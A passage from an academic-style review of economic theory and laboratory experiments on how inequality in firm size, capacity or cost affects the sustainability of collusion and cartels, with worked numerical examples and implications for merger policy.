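The threshold for 60/30/30 must therefore be above 1/3. It is at most 1/2, because the constant-share price war works there.

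Applying the same steps at other discount factors narrows this range. The large member will join a punishment only if 60 × [(1 − δ)p + δ] is at least 40, which sets a minimum for the price p. The small member can always earn at least 30p, so this minimum also limits how severely the group can punish it. Adding up the conditions against undercutting then rules out full collusion below δ = 0.38.

A tailored punishment works at δ = 0.45. The members sell 51.2, 24.4 and 24.4 units while colluding, and punish any deviation with one period in which the price is 0.55 and they sell 57, 21.5 and 21.5 units. For 80/20/20, the same reasoning rules out collusion below δ = 0.50. At δ = 0.60, that group can sell 68, 16 and 16 units while colluding, and punish any deviation with one period in which the price is two-thirds of normal and they sell 72, 14 and 14 units.

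| Capacities | δ needed if minmax punishments were always possible | Where the true threshold lies | δ* with constant shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40/40/40 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 60/30/30 | 0.33 | 0.38 to 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 80/20/20 | 0.33 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.67 |

More sophisticated punishments make collusion easier for both unequal groups, but it is still harder for them than for the equal group. The ranges for the two unequal groups don't overlap, so the order of the three groups stays the same whatever punishments they use. The constant-share formula overstates how much inequality hinders collusion in these groups, but it gets the direction of the effect right.

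These plans are also demanding for the members, who need one division of sales for normal times and another for the price war. Sellers who never communicate can't assign quotas, so the constant-share threshold may be closer to what they can achieve.

### Lacking the power and lacking the will

In this theory, inequality weakens punishment because small firms can't do much harm to a large one. Punishing the small firms is also difficult, though a common summary of the theory leaves this out.

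With proportional shares, the two small members of the 60/30/30 group have little power to punish the large one, because they can reduce its profit only from 50 to 40. They have little reason to refuse to take part in a punishment, though, since each can secure only 10 on its own and would have to lose a lot before leaving became more profitable.

A small member earns 25 while colluding, and the other two have enough capacity to reduce this to 10. But at low discount factors the large member isn't willing to carry out this punishment, because it would have to sell up to 60 units at a very low price to punish a rival that sells 25. In the 80/20/20 group, the others could reduce a small member's profit to zero, but the large member can secure a profit of 60 by staying out of the price war.

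A large member that can serve the whole market can be completely unwilling to punish. With capacities of 150/30/30 and 100 buyers, the large member could wipe out a small one's profit by itself, but only by charging nothing in every period of the punishment. It would never agree to this, because it can secure 40 per period by charging 1.

Lambson's 1994 paper fits this division. In it, the harshest credible punishments push the largest firm down to its minmax profit. According to Compte and colleagues' account of the paper, smaller firms keep more than their minmax profits unless all firms are very patient. The plan for 60/30/30 at δ = 0.45 follows the same pattern. Punishment leaves the large member with about 40, almost exactly what it can secure, while each small member keeps about 17.5, more than the 10 it can secure.

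A patient firm cares less about one bad period and more about the return to collusion. For 60/30/30, the argument that the large member would refuse to charge 1/3 therefore fails once δ reaches 0.5. The large member's reluctance depends on how much it values the future, but patience does not increase the small members' capacity.

### Can the right punishment discipline even the strongest member?

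Miklós-Thal (2008), in *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry*, disputes the idea that strong members are hard to punish. The paper considers firms with different production costs. Economists have similarly argued that a low-cost firm has little to fear from a price war because it does well even without collusion.

Suppose two sellers, each able to serve all 100 buyers, have production costs of 0 and 0.20 per unit. If they compete, the low-cost seller charges just under 0.20, takes the whole market and earns almost 20. If they collude at a price of 1 and split the buyers equally, the low-cost seller earns 50. It would gain an extra 50 once by undercutting, and a return to ordinary competition would then cost it only 30 per period, so δ would have to be at least 0.625 for it to keep colluding.

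Miklós-Thal points out that the high-cost seller can threaten a harsher punishment. It can charge a price of 0, with the understanding that all buyers will go to the low-cost seller if both charge the same. The low-cost seller then has to charge 0 as well and earns nothing. The high-cost seller is charging less than its own costs, but it loses no money because it sells nothing. Neither can do better that period by changing its price, so the punishment is credible. If the high-cost seller cheats, ordinary competition is enough to reduce its profit to zero. The threshold falls to 0.5, the same as for two sellers with equal costs.

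One objection is that no sensible firm would offer to sell below cost, because it would lose money on any sale. Miklós-Thal replies that with three or more firms, the punishers can take turns making the offer. With two, the high-cost firm needs to make it only during a short price war that ends in a return to collusion, provided the firms are patient enough to collude at all. More importantly, the result shows only that *some* collusion is as easy as it is among equals. When higher prices reduce demand, the low-cost firm prefers a lower price than its rival does. Unless one firm pays the other, the arrangements most profitable for both set the price above the one the low-cost firm would choose. Undercutting therefore gives it a better price as well as more customers, so the firms need more patience to sustain these arrangements than equal firms would.

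This reply doesn't carry over to the unequal groups above. Miklós-Thal assumes constant unit costs and no capacity limits, so any firm can take the whole market from any other and every minmax profit is zero. When rivals can serve only 60 of 100 buyers, no threat can take away the profit that the large seller earns from the other 40. In Miklós-Thal's model, the high-cost seller can also punish for free because it sells nothing during the punishment. But a large seller that cuts its price to punish a small one has to serve most of the market at the punishment price, because the small one can't serve everybody.

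The idea of choosing the punishment to fit the cheat does carry over, and it is how the sellers with 50 and 70 units collude at δ = 0.5. Miklós-Thal says the harshest punishments under unequal capacities are "quite difficult" to characterise, and doesn't claim to have found them.

The profit a seller can secure also depends on which buyers its rivals leave behind, except in models like that of Compte and colleagues, where all buyers are identical. In *Collusion with capacity constraints under a sales maximization rationing rule*, Notsu (2018) studied two equal sellers whose buyers differ in how much they will pay. Wealthy buyers may not want to queue for a bargain, in which case the cheap units go to people who value the product less, and the higher-priced seller is left with the buyers who will pay the most. If each seller can supply half of all potential buyers, this raises the profit a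 seller can secure to about two and a half times what it would be under economists' usual assumption that the buyers who value the product most get the cheap units first.

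## Theory: models in which the smallest member is the weak point

Compte and colleagues' threshold, k̂_n/K̂, depends on the largest member but not on how the others divide the remaining capacity. This is partly because capacity in their model is a hard limit. A seller with 20 units can't supply a 21st buyer, however low its price. Many small firms are less constrained, because they can run extra shifts at a higher cost or win customers from the whole market with one good product. Two later models allow for this, and in both the smallest member has the strongest reason to cheat. A third model keeps the hard limit but assumes prices are hidden, which makes the smallest member's cheating the hardest to notice.

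### Firms that choose how much to produce

In *Tacit Collusion, Cost Asymmetries, and Mergers*, Vasconcelos (2005) models firms that choose how much to produce, with the price depending on their total output. Each firm owns a share of an asset, such as capital, that affects its marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit). A firm with little capital can still expand, but each extra unit costs it more.

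In an invented example, two firms own 80% and 20% of the asset. The price is 120 minus their total output, and each firm's marginal cost is its output divided by its share of the asset. Together, the firms earn the most profit by making 40 units and selling them at 80. Their total cost is lowest when the large firm makes 32 units and the small firm makes 8, which gives both a marginal cost of 40.

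One more unit would then sell for about 80 and cost about 40 to make. It would also lower the price of each unit the firm already sells by 1, which costs the large firm about 32 and the small firm about 8. The extra unit would therefore add about 8 to the large firm's profit and 32 to the small firm's. If each expands to its most profitable output, the small firm raises its profit by 15% and the large firm by 0.5%.

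In a price war, the large firm is the one that wants to leave. If both firms double their output as a punishment, the price falls to 40 and neither makes any profit. By returning to its usual 32 units, the large firm would raise the price to 72 and earn 87% of its collusive profit. The small firm, by returning to its usual 8 units, would raise the price only to 48 and earn 47% of its own.

So the group holds together if and only if the smallest member can't gain by expanding in normal times and the largest can't gain by cutting back in a price war. Vasconcelos adapts Abreu's punishments to unequal firms. If the two firms in the example always produce in proportion to their assets and use a one-period price war followed by a return to collusion, they need a discount factor of at least 0.72, compared with 0.26 for two equal firms.

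With three members, the division between the two smaller ones also matters. If the members own 60%, 20% and 20% of the asset, the threshold in this example is 0.52. Moving half of one small member's assets to the other, for a 60/30/10 split, raises the threshold to 0.58. Garrod and Olczak summarise Vasconcelos's results as showing that collusion is harder when the largest firm is larger or the smallest firm is smaller.

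*Asymmetric Collusion and Merger Policy* (Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos, 2007) explains the problem similarly, arguing that small firms gain less from colluding relative to what they could earn by cheating, while punishment costs a large firm proportionally more. But the first point depends on the small firm being able to expand. In the quantity-setting model that Madio studied, one firm has a hard capacity limit and little incentive to leave the cartel.

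### Firms with different numbers of products

*The Coordinated Effects of Mergers in Differentiated Products Markets* (Kühn, 2004) measures a firm's size by the number of products it owns. The products are close but imperfect substitutes, such as brands of bottled water. They all cost the same to make and are equally popular, and no firm has a capacity limit, so the firms differ only in how many products they own. They set prices and see each other's prices.

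Suppose two firms own 80% and 20% of the products in a market with the demand function from Kühn's numerical example. Each product costs 40 to make, and a monopolist that owned all of them would charge 70. If both firms charge 70, the small firm's best way to cheat is to cut its price to about 63, which raises its profit per product by 9%. The large firm's best cut is to 67.50, which raises its profit per product by only 0.8%. The large firm gains less because it owns most of the products, so by cutting prices it would largely be taking customers from itself.

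The same fact makes the large firm reluctant to punish. Suppose a price war brings every price down to 40, where nobody makes a profit. The large firm could raise its prices to 65 and earn 83% of its collusive profit, because many customers who gave up one of its products would buy another. If the small firm raised its prices instead, it would lose more of its customers to its rival and could earn only 56% of its collusive profit.

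Kühn first assumes that all firms charge the same price in each period, including during price wars. Under this assumption, only two conditions matter: the smallest firm must keep to the collusive price, and the largest must keep to the punishment price. To hold a price of 70, the 80/20 pair needs a discount factor of 0.59, compared with 0.26 for an equal pair.

Groups in this model can also settle for less than the monopoly price, so inequality affects how high the collusive price is as well as whether collusion is possible at all. If the largest firm buys products from a middle-sized one, the highest price the group can sustain falls. If the smallest firm buys them, it rises. Kühn draws these conclusions for mergers:

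- A merger between the smallest firm and any firm except the largest raises the highest sustainable price.
- A merger between the largest firm and any firm except the smallest lowers it, as long as some collusion is still possible.
- A merger between the largest and the smallest can do either, because it removes the firm most tempted to cheat but creates an even more reluctant punisher. The price is more likely to fall if the next-smallest firm is also very small.

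Kühn presents these incentives as the opposite of those in the model of Compte and colleagues, where large firms have more reason to cheat and small ones are poor at punishing, but the two models treat large firms similarly. With proportional shares, a large seller's gain from cheating is no bigger relative to its sales than anyone else's, and the large seller is also the member that would abandon a harsher price war. The models differ mainly over small firms, because a capacity limit caps the number of customers a small firm can take by cheating and a short product line doesn't.

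### Letting the small firm charge less

A common price is a strange rule for firms of unequal capacity, because if the smallest is most tempted to undercut, the others could let it charge a little less and keep their own prices high. Kühn therefore dropped the rule and computed what two firms could achieve if they could use any credible punishment.

The computation starts with 400 possible prices for each firm. It removes every pair of prices that no credible future reward or punishment could sustain, uses the remaining pairs to work out which rewards and punishments are credible, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Many outcomes remain, so Kühn assumes that the firms choose among them by Nash bargaining, a standard formula for splitting the gains from an agreement. The reported example uses a discount factor of 1/3, and Kühn found the same general pattern with other parameter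 values.

The smaller firm is still the weak point. Its temptation to cheat limits the collusive prices, while the larger firm's usually doesn't. The smaller firm always charges less than the larger one, and its price falls as it loses products. When the firms are fairly similar in size, the larger firm's price rises as the smaller firm loses products. It can exceed the monopoly price of 70, because a high price sends customers to the smaller firm and makes colluding more attractive to it. The average price dips slightly at first and then also rises above 70.

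This undercuts the earlier conclusion that inequality lowers collusive prices, though the one about profits holds up better. Over a wide range, total profit per product falls as the firms become less equal, so two fairly similar firms can't make collusion more profitable by shifting products to the larger one. In a very unequal pair, further inequality lowers both firms' prices and raises profits. If a firm with 90% of the products bought the rest, welfare would rise in this example, since a monopolist has no small rival to keep colluding and would charge 70.

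Kühn notes that the price effects are small as long as equal firms could collude fully. The calculations also cover only two firms, so they can't show what happens to mid-sized members.

### When one seller is too big to collude

A firm that owns nearly all the products has little reason to collude or to punish. In Kühn's example, a seller with 95% of the products would charge about 69 even without collusion, so it would gain little even if its small rival cooperated perfectly. To punish that rival, which sells the other 5%, it would have to cut prices on its own 95%. The small firm can expect the large firm's price to stay near 70 whatever the small firm charges, so it sets its own most profitable price.

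Kühn concludes that a sufficiently dominant firm can't credibly take part in a collusive scheme, and that competition authorities should treat dominance by one firm and joint dominance by several as mutually exclusive. Kühn adds in a footnote that the result holds exactly only if all firms must charge the same price. Otherwise a small amount of collusion is always possible, though it barely affects prices when one firm is very dominant.

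### Sellers that see only their own sales

In Kühn's and Vasconcelos's models, everyone notices a deviation at once, but a small firm in a real market might hope to deviate unnoticed. Garrod and Olczak return to sellers with fixed capacities but let the number of buyers vary, and each seller sees only its own price and sales. Buyers see every price and divide among the sellers in proportion to capacity when prices are equal.

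Suppose a group has three members with capacities of 60, 30 and 30, in a market where any number of buyers from 96 to 104 is equally likely. If all three charge 1, the large member sells between 48 and 52 units and each small member sells between 24 and 26.

Now suppose one of the small members undercuts the others. It sells all 30 of its units and leaves the rest of the buyers to its two rivals. Even with 104 buyers, only 74 are left, so the large member sells 49.3 units and the other small one 24.7. These are their trigger levels, the most each could sell if a rival had undercut it. In general, member i's trigger level is

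k_i × (M_max − k_1) ÷ K_-1,

where M_max is the largest possible number of buyers, k_1 is the smallest member's capacity and K_-1 is the capacity of everyone else.

A member whose sales are above its trigger level knows that nobody has undercut it. If its sales are at or below that level, another member may have cheated or there may just have been few buyers. A member that cheats sells its entire capacity, which can't happen in this market when all members charge the same price, so it also knows that its rivals' sales are low. All members therefore know when the group has had a bad period, without ever communicating.

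Cheating by the large member would be obvious. It would take 60 buyers and leave at most 44, or 22 for each small member, whereas each sells at least 24 when everyone is honest. With 100 buyers, a cheating large member reduces its rivals' sales by 20%, but a cheating small member reduces them by only 7%. A small member that cheats takes fewer customers, and the loss is spread over rivals with more combined capacity. The trigger level therefore has to be set with the smallest member in mind.

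### Price wars without cheating

When there are fewer than 98.7 buyers, every member's sales fall below its trigger level even if they all charge 1. This happens in a third of all periods in this market. The members must then start a price war, although nobody has cheated and each member has good reason to believe that nobody has. If they let these periods pass without a price war, a member that did cheat could expect to go unpunished too.

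Firms punish by returning to the one-shot equilibrium for a fixed number of periods. At a discount factor of 0.9, the shortest price war that deters cheating lasts about four periods, and collusion between price wars lasts three periods on average. The average price, with later periods discounted, is 0.90.

The critical discount factor becomes

δ* = (k_n/K) ÷ (1 − f),

where f is the chance that low demand alone sets off a price war. For the 60/30/30 group, f is 1/3 and δ* is 0.75, up from 0.50 when everyone can see prices. Moving just five units from one small member to the other, for capacities of 60/35/25, raises f to 0.47 and δ* to 0.95. It also reduces the average collusive price to 0.82. With capacities of 40/40/40 there are no false alarms, and δ* stays at 0.33.

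The smallest member is a weak point here only because its cheating is hard to detect. With proportional sales, all members are equally tempted to cheat, and none is tempted to shirk a price war, because the price war is just ordinary competition.

The size of the largest member affects how patient the group must be, but not the average price once the group is patient enough. A group with capacities of 50/40/30 has a patience threshold of 0.63 instead of 0.75, but its collusive price also averages 0.90. When the largest member is bigger, each price war is milder, which raises profits, but the wars must last longer to deter cheating. Garrod and Olczak show that these effects cancel exactly.

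These results assume that a cheat serves every buyer who turns up until it runs out of capacity. A cautious cheat might sell a little less to keep its rivals above their trigger levels. Garrod and Olczak argue that this is often impractical, since the sales staff who determine total output usually don't know about the collusion. An illegal cartel can avoid the price wars more directly if its members secretly share their private information, as they do in *Collusion, Firm Numbers and Asymmetries Revisited* (Garrod and Olczak, 2016).

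### When collusion is cheaper for buyers than competition

Frequent price wars can make a colluding market cheaper than a competitive one. An example is the merger remedy that turned a 90/30 market into a 60/60 one, if prices are now secret and any number of buyers from 91 to 109 is equally likely. The 90/30 pair can't collude at any discount factor, and its competitive price averages 0.93. The 60/60 pair can collude if its discount factor is at least 0.82, but 39% of its collusive periods end in a price war, and its price averages 0.87. Buyers therefore pay less with the colluding pair, though they would pay even less, 0.80 on average, if the equal sellers competed.

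Garrod and Olczak conclude that authorities shouldn't assume that a merger leading to collusion is worse than one that leaves a single dominant seller. But their result holds only if demand varies by the right amount. In this example, if the number of buyers never differs from 100 by more than 8, the 60/60 pair's collusive price is at least as high as the 90/30 pair's competitive price. If it can differ by 10 or more, the equal pair can't collude either. An authority would have to know a lot about demand to rely on such a narrow exception.

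The table compares the three models when assets move between members and the total stays the same. The entries for Kühn assume a common price.

| Model | What is unequal | Who is most tempted to cheat | Who is most tempted to shirk punishment | Effect of enlarging the largest member | Effect of enlarging the smallest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos | Share of an asset that affects marginal cost | The smallest | The largest | Collusion is harder | Collusion is easier |
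| Kühn | Number of products | The smallest, per product | The largest | Collusion is harder and the highest sustainable price falls | Collusion is easier and the highest sustainable price rises |
| Garrod and Olczak | Capacity, with secret prices and varying demand | All equally, but the smallest is hardest to detect | Nobody | δ* rises; average collusive price unchanged | If false alarms occur, δ* falls and the average collusive price rises |

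## Theory: unequal groups that still hold together

In the models so far, every seller in the market belongs to the colluding group, and the question is whether the members will keep to the arrangement. *Cartel Stability under Capacity Constraints* (1999) criticises this approach for ignoring whether each seller wants to join. If sellers can stay out, inequality may lead to a partial cartel, in which only some sellers collude, rather than end collusion altogether.

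### Choosing whether to join

*Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms* (Bos and Harrington, 2010) lets sellers of unequal capacity make this choice. The sellers set prices, as in the model of Compte and colleagues, but here buyers want less as the price rises. The most important assumption is that any n − 1 of the n sellers can meet all the demand at the competitive price. The others can therefore serve the whole market without any one seller, however large, so a price war can always punish a member by wiping out its profit.

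This market scales up one of their examples. Buyers want 100 × (1 − p) units at price p, and production costs nothing. Competition would bring the price down to 0, and a monopolist would charge 0.50. The seven sellers have capacities of 40, 40, 40, 20, 10, 10 and 10, and each has a discount factor of 0.95.

Suppose the three largest sellers form a cartel. In the model, a cartel doesn't react to what outsiders do, so each outsider chooses the price that earns it the most today. That price is slightly below the cartel's, where the outsider sells everything it can make. It would sell nothing at a price above the cartel's, and at the same price it would share the buyers with the cartel and leave some of its capacity idle. A deeper cut would only reduce what it earns on the same units. The four outsiders therefore sell their full 50 units. The cartel serves the remaining buyers and does best at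 a price of 0.25, where it sells 25 units, or 8.3 per member.

An outsider with 10 units of capacity earns 2.50 in this market, while a cartel member with 40 units earns 2.08. The table shows why the large sellers stay in anyway. For a seller with 40 units, it compares staying in the cartel with leaving while the other two large sellers remain. For an outsider, it compares staying out with joining the three large sellers.

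| Seller's capacity | Price if it is out | Its profit if out | Price if it is in | Its profit if in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 2.08 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 5.00 | 0.35 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 2.50 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

When a seller joins the cartel, the price rises because the cartel holds back more capacity, but the new member has to cut its own sales. For a seller with 10 units, joining would raise the price by a fifth and cut its sales by more than three-quarters. Bos and Harrington prove that if a seller wants to join a given cartel, any larger seller would too, and that a small enough seller always stays out if the rest can collude without it. These small sellers choose to stay out, even though the cartel's members would always gain from having another member.

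A cartel is stable in this model if no member would rather leave and no outsider would rather join, assuming that everyone else stays put. If sellers are patient enough, there is always a stable cartel made up of the largest ones. It can be found by adding sellers one at a time, starting with the largest. The seller whose arrival first makes a price above cost possible wants to join, because it would otherwise earn nothing. The process then continues until the next seller refuses or nobody is left. At that point the smallest member wants to be in, so all the larger members do too, and the largest outsider, if there is one, wants to stay out, as do all the smaller ones.

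### Why every member is equally tempted

The members divide the cartel's sales in proportion to capacity. Write K_C for the cartel's total capacity and S for its total sales. Member i sells S × k_i/K_C in each period. If it undercuts the others, it sells k_i once and earns nothing afterwards, so it stays loyal if

S × k_i/K_C ≥ (1 − δ) × k_i.

The member's own capacity cancels, so every member faces the same condition, S/K_C ≥ 1 − δ. The three large sellers in the example sell 25 units out of a capacity of 120, so each needs a discount factor of at least 0.79.

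Outsiders make collusion harder to sustain because they take sales from the members. A cartel can raise the price at all only if δ is above (K − M)/K_C, where M now stands for demand at the competitive price. In the example, this threshold is 0.41 for a cartel of all seven sellers and 0.58 for the three largest. If δ were 0.55, the three largest couldn't collude on their own. The seller with 20 units would then join, because otherwise nobody would earn anything, but the four could raise the price only to 0.07. Less patient sellers may therefore form a larger cartel with a lower price.

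For a cartel of all the sellers, the threshold is 1 − M/K, as in the model of Compte and colleagues when the smaller members can serve the market without the largest. So Bos and Harrington don't contradict the claim that inequality weakens collusion. They assume away the main cause of this effect, the shortage of punishment power, and instead study who colludes and at what price.

Once punishment power is guaranteed, inequality can even raise prices. If the seven sellers in the example divided the same 170 units equally, four of them would form the stable cartel and charge about 0.14. The unequal group charges 0.25 because its three large sellers bring more capacity into the cartel than four equal sellers would.

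### Mergers in the middle

In this model, the most worrying mergers are often between medium-sized firms. Suppose eight sellers have capacities of 40, 40, 20, 20, 20, 10, 10 and 10. Only the two largest collude, and the price is 0.05. If two of the sellers with 20 units merge, the new firm is big enough to want to join them, and the price rises to 0.25.

A merger between two cartel members changes nothing, since the cartel still controls the same capacity. A merger between a member and a small outsider can lower the price. In an example with eight sellers, whose capacities are 40, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 10 and 10, the largest seller and two with 20 units form a cartel and charge 0.10. If one of those two buys a seller with 10 units, collusion can survive without the other, so the other leaves and the price falls to 0.05.

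To see how common such cases are, Bos and Harrington simulated 100,000 random markets for each number of sellers from five to ten. With nine sellers, a merger between two of the three medium-sized ones raised the price by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.009 for two small sellers and zero for two large ones. With only five sellers, a merger between the two smallest had the biggest effect. The simulations leave out any merger after which the other firms couldn't serve the market, so they don't cover the mergers that weaken punishment in Compte and colleagues' model.

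The definition of stability is also open to question. In the market with five sellers of 20 units each, a cartel member of that size earns 0.25, while an outsider of the same size earns 2.00. A member that expected an outsider to take its place would leave, and its replacement would then have the same reason to leave. Bos and Harrington acknowledge that if sellers think ahead in this way, there may be no stable cartel.

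Bos and Harrington also consider whether a cartel could attract outsiders with a bigger quota. In the seven-seller market, the seller with 20 units would join if it received at least 41% of the cartel's sales, and the three large sellers could still gain. But the new member would then sell more than twice as much as members with twice its capacity. Bos and Harrington consider this unrealistic, and add that cartels may avoid renegotiating the division of sales because the talks could destroy them.

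Elewa (2022), in *Capacity Constraints, Collusion, and Trade Liberalization*, studies which sellers join a cartel when some are foreign. Lower trade costs make foreign sellers more inclined to join, and if they are large enough, opening the market to trade can raise the price.

### One small firm among large ones

In Bos and Harrington's model, cartel members always welcome a new member because the new member holds back some of its output. A very small firm may have nothing to hold back. Madio and Pignataro study this case in a quantity-setting model where two firms have no capacity limit and a third can make at most k units. If a firm cheats, the firms punish it by competing normally from then on.

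In an invented example, one small firm and two large ones sell identical products, production costs nothing, and the price is 120 minus total output. A cartel of all three earns the most by making 60 units and selling them at a price of 60. The small firm produces as much as its capacity allows, up to an equal share of 20 units, and the large firms split the rest. The table shows what each large firm earns per period.

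| Small firm's capacity | Colluding | Cheating | After collusion breaks down | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,800 | 2,025 | 1,600 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 1,806 | 1,344 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 1,111 | 0.82 |
| 30 or more | 1,200 | 1,600 | 900 | 0.57 |

The large firms alone determine the threshold, because the small firm's limited capacity makes cheating less attractive to it. As the small firm grows from 0 to 20 units, its sales come out of the large firms' quotas, so the large firms have more to gain by expanding and less to lose if collusion ends. Between 20 and 30 units, the small firm's quota stays at 20, and it would use the extra capacity only if collusion broke down. That makes the punishment harsher and collusion easier. Beyond 30 units, it wouldn't use the extra capacity even if collusion broke down, so the threshold stops changing.

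This pattern is weak evidence against the usual claim that inequality makes collusion harder. The firms become more equal as the small one grows from 0 to 20 units, but the market also goes from two sellers to three, which alone makes collusion harder. From 20 to 30 units, greater equality helps collusion, as the claim predicts.

The size of the rise also depends on the punishment being mild. Madio and Pignataro consider an alternative in which the large firms' price drops to zero for one period before everyone returns to collusion. They stress that the threshold still rises and then falls, but in this example it would rise only from 0.50 to 0.52, then fall to 0.42 when the small firm has 30 units.

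The large firms can also collude without the small one. Suppose the small firm has a capacity of 10 units. If all three collude, the price is 60, each large firm earns 1,500 and the small one earns 600. If only the large firms collude, they ignore how their output affects the small firm's profit, so each expands from 25 to 27.5 units and the price falls to 55. Each large firm then earns slightly more, about 1,512, and the small one earns 550.

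Who leaves whom out depends on the small firm's capacity, provided the firms are patient enough for the arrangement in question:

- Below about 22 units, the large firms prefer to collude without the small one.
- From about 22 to 25 units, all three prefer a cartel that includes everyone.
- From about 25 to 35 units, the small firm would rather stay out and produce at full capacity, and the large firms may tolerate this and keep colluding.
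- Above about 35 units, the large firms would earn less by colluding alone than by competing, so only a cartel of all three can work.

The third case requires the small firm to convince the others that it will produce at full capacity whatever they do. Madio and Pignataro concede that small firms usually might not be able to bring about such an arrangement.

Leaving the small firm out can also make collusion possible when a cartel of all three would fail. When the small firm has 20 units, the full cartel needs a discount factor of 0.82, but the two large firms can collude alone at 0.53. Inequality among the three still makes the full cartel fragile, but the two large firms are equal in size.

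### A leader that pays for the cartel

None of these models includes the cost of running a cartel, which involves organising it, checking the members' sales and perhaps buying out a newcomer that threatens it. Ganslandt and colleagues assume that the members can't share this cost and that the largest firm pays all of it. Their firms sell similar but not identical products and differ in production costs rather than capacity, with one firm producing for free and its rival paying c per unit.

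In the numerical example, δ is 0.9. With profits multiplied by 100 for readability, two equally efficient firms each earn 36.0 per period when they compete and 37.5 when they collude. Given its temptation to cheat, the leader would pay at most 1.2 per period to run the cartel. If the rival's unit cost is 0.30, collusion is worth more to the leader, and it would pay up to 1.8.

Suppose running the cartel costs 1.5 per period. Two equal firms won't collude, because neither is willing to pay. Collusion becomes possible when the rival's unit cost is between about 0.15 and 0.36. Above 0.36, the less efficient firm prefers to cheat.

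In the published version, *Endogenous Mergers and Collusion in Asymmetric Market Structures*, Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos (2012) conclude that moderately unequal markets are the most favourable to collusion. They also warn that if authorities block mergers that would make firms equal, firms may instead choose one that leaves them unequal and more likely to collude.

This contradicts the claim that more inequality always makes collusion harder, but the exception depends on how the cartel divides its gains. It holds if the firms maximise their joint profit or raise their prices by equal amounts, because the leader's gain then grows with inequality. If they keep their pre-collusion market shares, the leader gains less as inequality grows, and the cost of running the cartel makes inequality even more harmful to collusion. Ganslandt and colleagues acknowledge that keeping market shares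 constant is one of the most common rules.

Their main illustration is a European heating-pipe cartel of the 1990s, led by the engineering company ABB. ABB bought up other producers and complained that it was unfairly bearing the whole cost of reorganising the industry. Davies and De, in *Ringleaders in larger number, asymmetric cartels*, looked at 89 European cartels and found that ringleaders were more likely in those with many members of very different sizes. This fits the idea that unequal groups need more organising, but it doesn't show that equal groups fail for lack of a leader, since they may not need one.

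### When it pays to talk

If equal sellers can collude without communicating, they have little reason to risk forming an illegal cartel, but unequal sellers may gain much more from communicating. Garrod and Olczak compare tacit with explicit collusion in *Collusion, Firm Numbers and Asymmetries Revisited*, and their model of hidden prices and varying demand can illustrate this difference.

This example uses the earlier market, in which the number of buyers varies between 96 and 104, with δ = 0.9. The 40/40/40 group has no false alarms, so it can charge 1 in every period without communicating. Secret meetings would expose its members to fines and gain them nothing. Without communicating, the 60/30/30 group gets an average price of only 0.90 because of its price wars. A 60/35/25 group can't collude tacitly, and its competitive price averages 0.80. If the members of either unequal group met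 and exchanged honest sales figures, they could keep the price at 1.

The gain from talking is therefore zero for the equal group, 0.10 per unit for the 60/30/30 group and 0.20 for the 60/35/25 group. Whether a cartel is worthwhile depends on whether this gain exceeds the expected fines. Inequality still makes collusion harder here, since the unequal groups need more patience than the equal one even with honest sales figures. But it also makes explicit collusion more attractive relative to tacit collusion. Explicit collusion is more attractive still because sellers who talk can agree on quotas and tailored punishments.

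Davies and Olczak (2008), in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, report that prosecuted cartels have six members on average and that the members are often very unequal. They doubt that one model can explain both tacit and explicit collusion, and ask whether firms form cartels only when they cannot collude tacitly, which is legally safer. If so, unequal groups would be common among prosecuted cartels because inequality makes tacit collusion difficult.

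## Laboratory experiments with people in unequal markets

Real mergers are poor tests of these theories because they usually change the firms' costs and products as well as their sizes. In a laboratory, an experimenter can move capacity from one seller to another without changing anything else. The participants, often students, play the sellers and earn money according to their profits. Fonseca and Normann ran the most direct test of the capacity model, designing their experiment around the threshold k_n/K.

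### Four markets with the same total capacity

Fonseca and Normann recruited 60 people at Royal Holloway, University of London, in 2004 and 2005. Each person played one seller in a group of two or three that stayed together for the whole session. Every market had 300 simulated buyers, who would each pay up to 100 for one unit, and the sellers had a combined capacity of 402 units. The markets differed only in the number of sellers and the division of capacity, and six groups played each version.

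The participants knew everyone's capacity. In each period they set their prices simultaneously, then saw all the prices and profits. A session lasted at least 30 periods. From then on, each period had a 5/6 chance of being followed by another, which works like a discount factor of 0.83.

The table compares the average price per unit sold, from the eleventh period onwards, with what theory predicts.

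| Capacities | Average price | One-shot prediction | Difference | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 134/134/134 | 64.69 | 32.00 | +32.69 | 0.33 |
| 160/134/108 | 43.56 | 47.91 | −4.35 | 0.40 |
| 201/201 | 78.44 | 66.00 | +12.44 | 0.50 |
| 268/134 | 73.39 | 83.00 | −9.61 | 0.67 |

The one-shot equilibrium and the theory of collusion make opposite predictions about inequality, because a bigger largest seller raises both the one-shot price and δ*. (Fonseca and Normann's written proposition has δ* falling as the largest seller grows, but this is a slip. Their formula and the rest of the article have it rising.)

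Inequality lowered prices, as the theory of collusion predicts. Among groups with the same number of sellers, the unequal ones charged about 12 points less on average, although their one-shot equilibrium prices are 16 or 17 points higher. But the effect wasn't larger where inequality raises δ* more. Inequality lowered prices by 21 points in groups of three, where it raises δ* by only 0.07, and by 5 points in pairs, where it raises δ* by 0.17. The difference in pairs is significant only at the 10% level.

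The theory of collusion was worse at predicting the effect of the number of sellers. With total capacity fixed, three equal sellers should find it easier to collude than two, because each seller's rivals can punish it more severely. But two sellers charged about 20 points more than three did. The one-shot equilibrium predicts this difference. It is also unsurprising, since an unspoken understanding is probably easier to reach with one rival than with two, which the model doesn't account for. Fonseca and Normann didn't test larger groups, because successful collusion had rarely occurred in earlier experiments with more than three sellers.

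A merger that turns 134/134/134 into 268/134 combines both effects. It raised the average price by about 9 points, but the increase was not statistically significant. If an authority then made the larger firm hand over 67 units to its rival, the market would become 201/201. In the one-shot equilibrium, this remedy would lower the price from 83 to 66, but the equal pairs in the experiment charged 5 points more than the unequal ones. Fonseca and Normann conclude that remedies meant to equalize firms can backfire.

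### Were the equal sellers really colluding?

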